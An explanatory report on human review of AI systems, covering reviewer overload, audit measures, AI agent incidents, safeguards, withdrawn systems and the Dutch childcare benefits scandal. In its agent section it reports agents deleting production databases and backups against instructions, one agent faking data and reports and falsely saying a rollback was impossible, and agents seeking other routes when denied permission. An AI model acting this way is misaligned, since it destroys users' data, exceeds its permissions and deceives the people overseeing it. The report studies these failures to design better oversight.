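A hospital committee that receives 40 change requests for a two-hour meeting has three minutes for each. Its members would probably respond like the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who said that when using AI agents they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

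Reviewers may also lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code is inside.

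Some reviewers understand the problem but cannot stop it, like the testers whose doubts did not prevent OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o release. Others are blamed for a system they do not control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person held responsible should be someone who understood the system and could influence it, which would rule out naming a manager who could do neither.

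An auditor can look for signs of each problem in an organisation's records:

| Problem | Sign in the records | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Approvals per meeting rise but the hours do not | The changes have become simpler |
| Time pressure | Approvals cluster just before release, or come before the test results | Reviewers saw a complete draft earlier |
| Missing information | Nobody opened the test report, and the comments are identical | Reviewers read a printed copy |
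| No power to refuse | Managers reverse every refusal, or announce the release date before the review | The refusals were mistaken, and the file explains why |
| Blame without authority | Incident reports name a reviewer who had no access to stop the system | The reviewer could order someone else to stop it |

Several signs together justify interviewing the reviewers, though a single sign proves little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from the approval, choosing people with the right expertise, and rotating them between tasks. A committee can also limit how many changes it considers at each meeting and send minor ones to the system's owner.

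Fewer individual approvals do not always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agents more often.

### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting faulty changes among the real ones. A hospital might submit a sepsis model that misses more sepsis cases among cancer patients, a new threshold with no local test results, or a request to delete logs that are under a legal hold. Someone outside the review committee keeps a list of the planted changes and blocks any that the reviewers approve. The hospital should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when.

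Suppose the hospital plants 20 faulty changes and the reviewers catch 14. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%, so they might be missing anywhere from about half of such faults to about one in seven. If they caught 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. Few committees see enough changes to hide 100 planted ones among them, so most will have to combine results over several years.

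The hospital should also plant sound changes, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 20 faults but block every useful update. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people who work with AI have to measure whether they leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that tests with planted faults can overstate how well reviewers detect faults, and notes that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. If half the changes in a test are faulty, reviewers will soon start looking for faults, but in ordinary work perhaps one change in 50 is faulty. The hospital should therefore spread planted changes thinly through the year and base them on real past failures.

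Three other measures are easier to collect, but each can mislead.

A low refusal rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that developers submit good work. Suppose a committee considers 200 changes, four of them faulty. If it catches 70% of the faulty ones and never refuses a sound one, it will refuse about 1.4% of all changes. A committee that refused one change in 20 at random would have a refusal rate of 5% but catch only about 5% of the faulty changes. A target for refusals would therefore reward the random committee over the more accurate one.

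**Time per review.** Approving a retrained model in 20 seconds is a bad sign. But a long review may only mean that someone left the page open during lunch, and an expert may find a fault quickly. Review times are most useful when the hospital compares them with the length of the evidence, since nobody can read a 60-page report in two minutes.

High agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they catch bad decisions. If each approves 95% of changes at random, they will agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). They may also agree because both relied on the same misleading summary, a point Beck and colleagues make about people who check the same AI suggestions. The second reviewer should work from the original evidence without knowing the first one's decision, and agreement on refusals should be counted separately.

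The hospital can also recheck real approvals. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that a kind of work no longer needs review once about 3/*q* independent checks have found no faults, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. A 2% rate requires 150 clean checks. The hospital could apply this rule to spelling corrections, but it will probably never have 150 comparable retrainings.

### When an AI agent makes the change

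AI agents can now install updates, change settings and delete files themselves, and they can finish before a reviewer has started reading the log. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service whose AI agent builds software from written instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and posting about it daily. On 17 July, in a post that TechTarget quotes, he complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". The next day he posted that it had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

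The freeze had not removed the agent's access to live data. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. In a post quoted by Dhaka Stream, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

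Lemkin could easily have lost the data by believing the agent. After an incident like this, people should check the backups and documentation themselves before accepting an agent's account of what they can recover.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It made the deletion in nine seconds with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day.

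*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But Crane put more of the blame on the systems around it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists his main complaints: Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the agent's access token also worked outside the test environment.

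Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Most public information comes from Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but customers can check for each weakness he describes.

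#### Safeguards

Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but instructions are no substitute for technical limits. In a similar case Yan mentions, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting her email anyway. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to do more than staff intended.

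The first limit is on permissions. An agent that tests a new sepsis model needs a copy of the data, but not access to the live system. It should not be able to edit the pass marks, approve its own results or delete the previous version. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents look for another route when a person denies permission, and that they can exceed a task while staying within their permissions. So a hospital should give an agent only the access each task needs and withdraw it when the task ends.

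Irreversible steps need separate approval. The agent can prepare a deletion, but other software should hold the password needed to carry it out and release it only after a person agrees. The request should describe the effect in plain words, such as "This deletes the live patient database and all three backups." *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether an action is recoverable. If agents ask only about irreversible steps, reviewers will see fewer requests and have more time to read each one. But a third of Yan's participants approved a permanent deletion when asked about every action, so the approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent its task.

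Since reviewers will still miss some mistakes, the organisation also needs backups that the agent cannot reach. They should be in a separate account, with different credentials and a delay before any deletion takes effect. The benefits agency's 14-day block before erasure would work here too. The mistake at PocketOS took nine seconds to make, and this delay would have given the company two weeks to notice it.

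## Accountability and trust after a change or withdrawal

Switching off a system does not reverse the decisions people made with it. After the benefits agency retires its model in 2027, some claimants will still have debts from waiting three weeks for a payment, and their case files may still show the queue the model assigned them to. Some will have complaints that nobody at the agency feels responsible for.

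### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School calls these lasting effects "AI debris". In *AI Debris*, he sorts them into six kinds and gives evaluators a question for identifying each. The last column applies his questions to the benefits agency.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? | New claimants assume that a computer will reject them, and don't apply |
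| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible today for putting things right? | The senior responsible officer has left, and old complaints have no owner |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | Caseworkers no longer recognise an urgent claim |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Case files still say "standard queue" |
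| Procedural | Does the way of working still assume that the system exists? | The claim form has a box for the score, and staff treat an empty box as "not urgent" |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from the system's past decisions? | A claimant lost her home while she waited, and has had no compensation |

The distinctions are useful because each kind needs a different repair. If staff erased "standard queue" from every file, they would fix the data but could still treat an empty box as "not urgent".

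Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing a system. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system and who authorised the decision. It preserves the outputs, logs and data, compares the system's intended use with its actual use, and reviews past failures and near misses. It then looks for each kind of debris, for example by comparing written procedures from before and after the system. Later steps include keeping appeals and compensation available, naming an officer who answers for the remaining harm, and telling the public what went wrong.

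The protocol is only a proposal, and Frimpong points out that an organisation that follows it has to produce the evidence "most likely to be used against them" in court. He therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it, and if the law gives some protection to organisations that disclose failures in good faith. That protection would need careful limits, because it would weaken the redress the protocol is meant to secure if it stopped claimants from using an incident review in an appeal. Lawmakers could instead protect the employees who report a failure and leave the organisation liable for the harm.

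Little evidence also exists on how often these effects occur. One of Frimpong's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from ten years of hiring decisions, most of them in favour of men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Recruiters saw its ratings, which might have influenced how they judged applicants even after Amazon dropped the tool. But Amazon has published no review of what happened next, and no independent auditor examined the tool. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring is an inference. His other case has a much fuller public record.

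### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The algorithm used nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately targeted families with a migration background, according to a 2021 Amnesty International report that Frimpong cites. Officials ordered parents to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

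In 2020 the government decided to compensate the victims, and at first it expected several thousand. Frimpong still uses the figure of about 26,000 families from that year's parliamentary inquiry. The number has since grown considerably, as the finance ministry's progress report, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), shows:

| Position on 31 December 2025 | Figure |
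|---|---|
| Parents who applied for redress | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award in the main assessment | €40,418 |
| Objections to decisions | 19,903, of which 11,200 were closed |
| Penalties the government paid for deciding late | More than €59 million |
| Parents compensated for additional losses, such as a job or home | 3,348 |

These figures do not show how many people the algorithm harmed. Officials stopped benefits unfairly from 2004, nine years before the algorithm came into use. When the government decides whether officials were biased against a parent, it applies five criteria, such as whether they stopped the benefit without an individual assessment. None of the five is whether the algorithm had flagged the parent. A parent could therefore count as a victim even if the algorithm played no part.

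#### Delays

Nearly every parent had the result of the main assessment by the end of 2025, but claims for additional losses have moved much more slowly. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, state secretary Sandra Palmen put the total number of these claims at more than 20,000 and expected it to reach about 26,000. The original route, through a committee that assessed each person's losses, would have taken at least another ten to twenty years. The government is moving parents to faster routes that use standard amounts and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027.

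It may well miss that date. The foundation that most parents choose was closing about 300 claims a month in September and needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In June 2026 the Council of State, which hears appeals against government decisions, concluded that penalties for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. In December it found that it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on actual losses, as the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) explains. It will keep giving the benefits service a standard two-week deadline.

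#### A dispute over old letters

Many parents qualified for compensation because officials had apparently stopped their benefit without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of these parents were not really victims. The tax administration had records of the letters it sent, but according to NRC's sources, politicians stopped the redress staff from using those records. The politicians assumed the records were incomplete and feared that the government would seem to be treating parents unfairly again. Government auditors later found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

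Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show only that someone sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent answered. Establishing who was a victim would require reassessing every parent, which she has ruled out, and parents will keep their money. However, officials now use the letter records in objections and court cases. Two parents with the same history could therefore get different results, depending on when officials decided their cases.

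#### Who answered for it

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the first inquiry. A second inquiry reported in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. That finding is important, but it spreads blame widely and does not identify which official must correct a parent's file.

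Some families are still going to court to establish who is responsible. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Families who had children removed by social workers expected the government to re-examine all their files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government is not doing so for now, despite its promise.

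### An appeal two years after retirement

The benefits agency can prepare for such disputes by keeping the records an appeal will need. Suppose a woman applied for emergency benefits on 9 November 2026. She had lost her job in September and was behind with her rent. The model put her in the standard queue, and her landlord evicted her before the payment arrived three weeks later. In June 2029, two years after the agency retired the model, she asks for compensation. An appeals officer who had no part in the original decision tries to answer four questions.

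1. Which version decided? The log names version 4, with a threshold of 60 for the urgent queue. The agency had replaced version 3 only a week before she applied.
2. Which inputs did it use? The log gives her monthly income as €2,100, which came from the tax office. On her form she had written zero. The tax office had not yet recorded that she had lost her job.
3. Who approved that version? The head of casework and the senior responsible officer signed the approval in October 2026. The test report in front of them warned that version 4 missed half of the urgent claims from people who had recently lost a job, and they added no safeguard.
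4. Can the agency reproduce the decision? The records manager runs the sealed copy of version 4 on the logged inputs and gets a score of 41, the same as in the log. With the income changed to zero and everything else left alone, the score rises to 74. The outdated income therefore put her in the wrong queue.

The officer still has to read the application and decide whether it was urgent. A matching score proves only that the agency has found out what the model did, and the model could be wrong even with the right income. The officer agrees that her claim was urgent and upholds the appeal. The approval file also shows that the fault lay with the two managers, not with the caseworker who opened her claim three weeks later.

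#### The record that defeats the appeal

The appeal could survive the loss of some of these records but not others.

| Missing record | What the officer can no longer establish | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Whether version 3 or version 4 decided | The release date, or a run of both versions |
| Approval file | Who knew about the weakness | Emails and witnesses. The agency still has to answer for the harm |
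| Weights or threshold | Whether the right income would have changed the result | Perhaps the test report, though it describes a group and not her case |
| Logged inputs and score | What the model knew about her, and what it did | Usually nothing |

The missing log is most harmful because other records change. By 2029 the tax office has corrected her income for autumn 2026 to zero. If the officer had no log and ran version 4 on the corrected figure, it would score her at 74. The agency could then tell her in good faith that the model had put her in the urgent queue and something else must have caused the delay. The payment date would show that she had waited, but not why. A log should therefore store the values the model used, not just a link to a record that someone may update.

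If the burden of proof were on the agency, she would win when it had lost the log, because it could not show that it had treated her correctly. This rule would give the agency a good reason to keep records, but the Dutch dispute over letters suggests that it may also lead to payments to people who suffered no error.

In a similar dispute over labels, some Dutch parents suspect that the benefits service's systems wrongly describe them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The service has refused them a payment, and they can hardly contest the label without knowing whether it exists. In a November 2026 interim ruling, the Council of State said the service must provide more information in these cases (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026).

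Records also have to reach the person who is appealing. Early in the Dutch redress programme, parents could request a personal file with nearly every document about their benefits. These files took so long to compile that most requests stayed in a queue. Since summer 2025, staff have been phoning the waiting parents to offer a smaller file. About a third wanted it, and most of the parents said they needed no more information. The government also tried giving lawyers files with fewer passages blacked out, in return for confidentiality. It dropped the idea because this saved little time and the lawyers could not always show the files to their own clients. The benefits agency could avoid some of this work by designing its log so that staff can export one claimant's entry without anyone else's data.

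### Trust after an update

A system's users can lose confidence in it even when an update makes it more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies updates that conflict with what users have learned about a system. People who work with an AI system gradually discover where it fails, and check its results there. If an update moves the errors elsewhere, users will be checking the wrong cases.

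Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alert on 500 medical patients and 500 surgical patients. Nurses know that the old version works poorly on surgical patients, so they assess those patients themselves and accept its results for medical patients.

| Who judges | Medical patients right | Surgical patients right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 490 | 350 | 840 |
| Old version, with nurses judging surgical patients | 490 | 450 | 940 |
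| New version alone | 460 | 490 | 950 |
| New version, with nurses judging surgical patients as before | 460 | 450 | 910 |

The new version gets 110 more patients right than the old one, but the nurses and the software together get 30 fewer right than before. If the hospital tells the nurses that the new version is reliable for surgical patients, they can accept its results for those patients too and get 950 right. If the notice mentioned only the better average, the nurses would not know which habit to change.

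In 2019, Bansal and colleagues tested machine learning methods in three high-stakes fields and found that they did not produce updates compatible with users' experience. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets developers decide how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. Sheng and Lu found that newer language models also have negative flips, meaning that an updated model gets some cases wrong that the previous version got right.

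Advance notice of a change or withdrawal may affect trust as well as performance. Users' anger at the sudden removal of GPT-4o suggests that it does, but their protest posts cannot show how much trust a warning would have preserved.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a belief that a system or institution will do its job well, while trustworthiness is whether it does. An organisation can increase trust without improving trustworthiness.

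*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations from an AI system that was about as accurate as the people using it. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong, and did not improve the results that people and the system achieved together. Reviewers can also overestimate their own control, as the participants in Yan's experiment did.

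The Dutch redress programme shows how people respond to human review and a right to object. In the third quarter of 2025, parents rated the main assessment 7.1 out of 10 on average, and their personal case handler 8.2. Most surveyed parents who had objected to a decision found the staff helpful, but only a minority thought the final decision did justice to their situation. The surveys did not compare these parents with others who had no case handler or no right to object, so they cannot show whether either one increased trust.

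The ratings are also weak evidence of whether the decisions were right. Of the objections they formally decided, officials upheld 21% in full and 16% in part. People who object are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision, so the error rate among all parents was probably lower. But nearly half of the closed objections ended without a formal decision, often because the two sides settled, and some of those may also have involved errors.

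A review can change many results without making them more accurate. The main assessment recognised about 14,740 parents whom a quicker first check had not. Staff had more time and information, and parents could tell their own story, so many of these changes were probably corrections. But if NRC is right about the letters, some of the changes were new mistakes. Finding out would require independent reviewers to reassess a sample of cases using all the records.

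An agency can test whether its own efforts to build trust also help people to challenge mistakes. Suppose it randomly sends one of two letters to 2,000 claimants. Letter A says that an experienced member of staff reviewed the decision. Letter B lists the facts behind the decision and explains how to appeal. Independent caseworkers then read every claim and find 100 wrong decisions in each group. The results might look like this:

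| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the agency, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Appeals from the 100 people with a wrong decision | 15 | 50 |
| Appeals from the 900 people with a right decision | 90 | 45 |

Letter A produces more trust, but 85 people who received a wrong decision do not appeal. With letter B, more than half of the appeals are justified, compared with one in seven for letter A, and staff have fewer appeals to read. The agency should choose letter B despite its lower trust score, and use the 50 justified appeals to find out what keeps going wrong.
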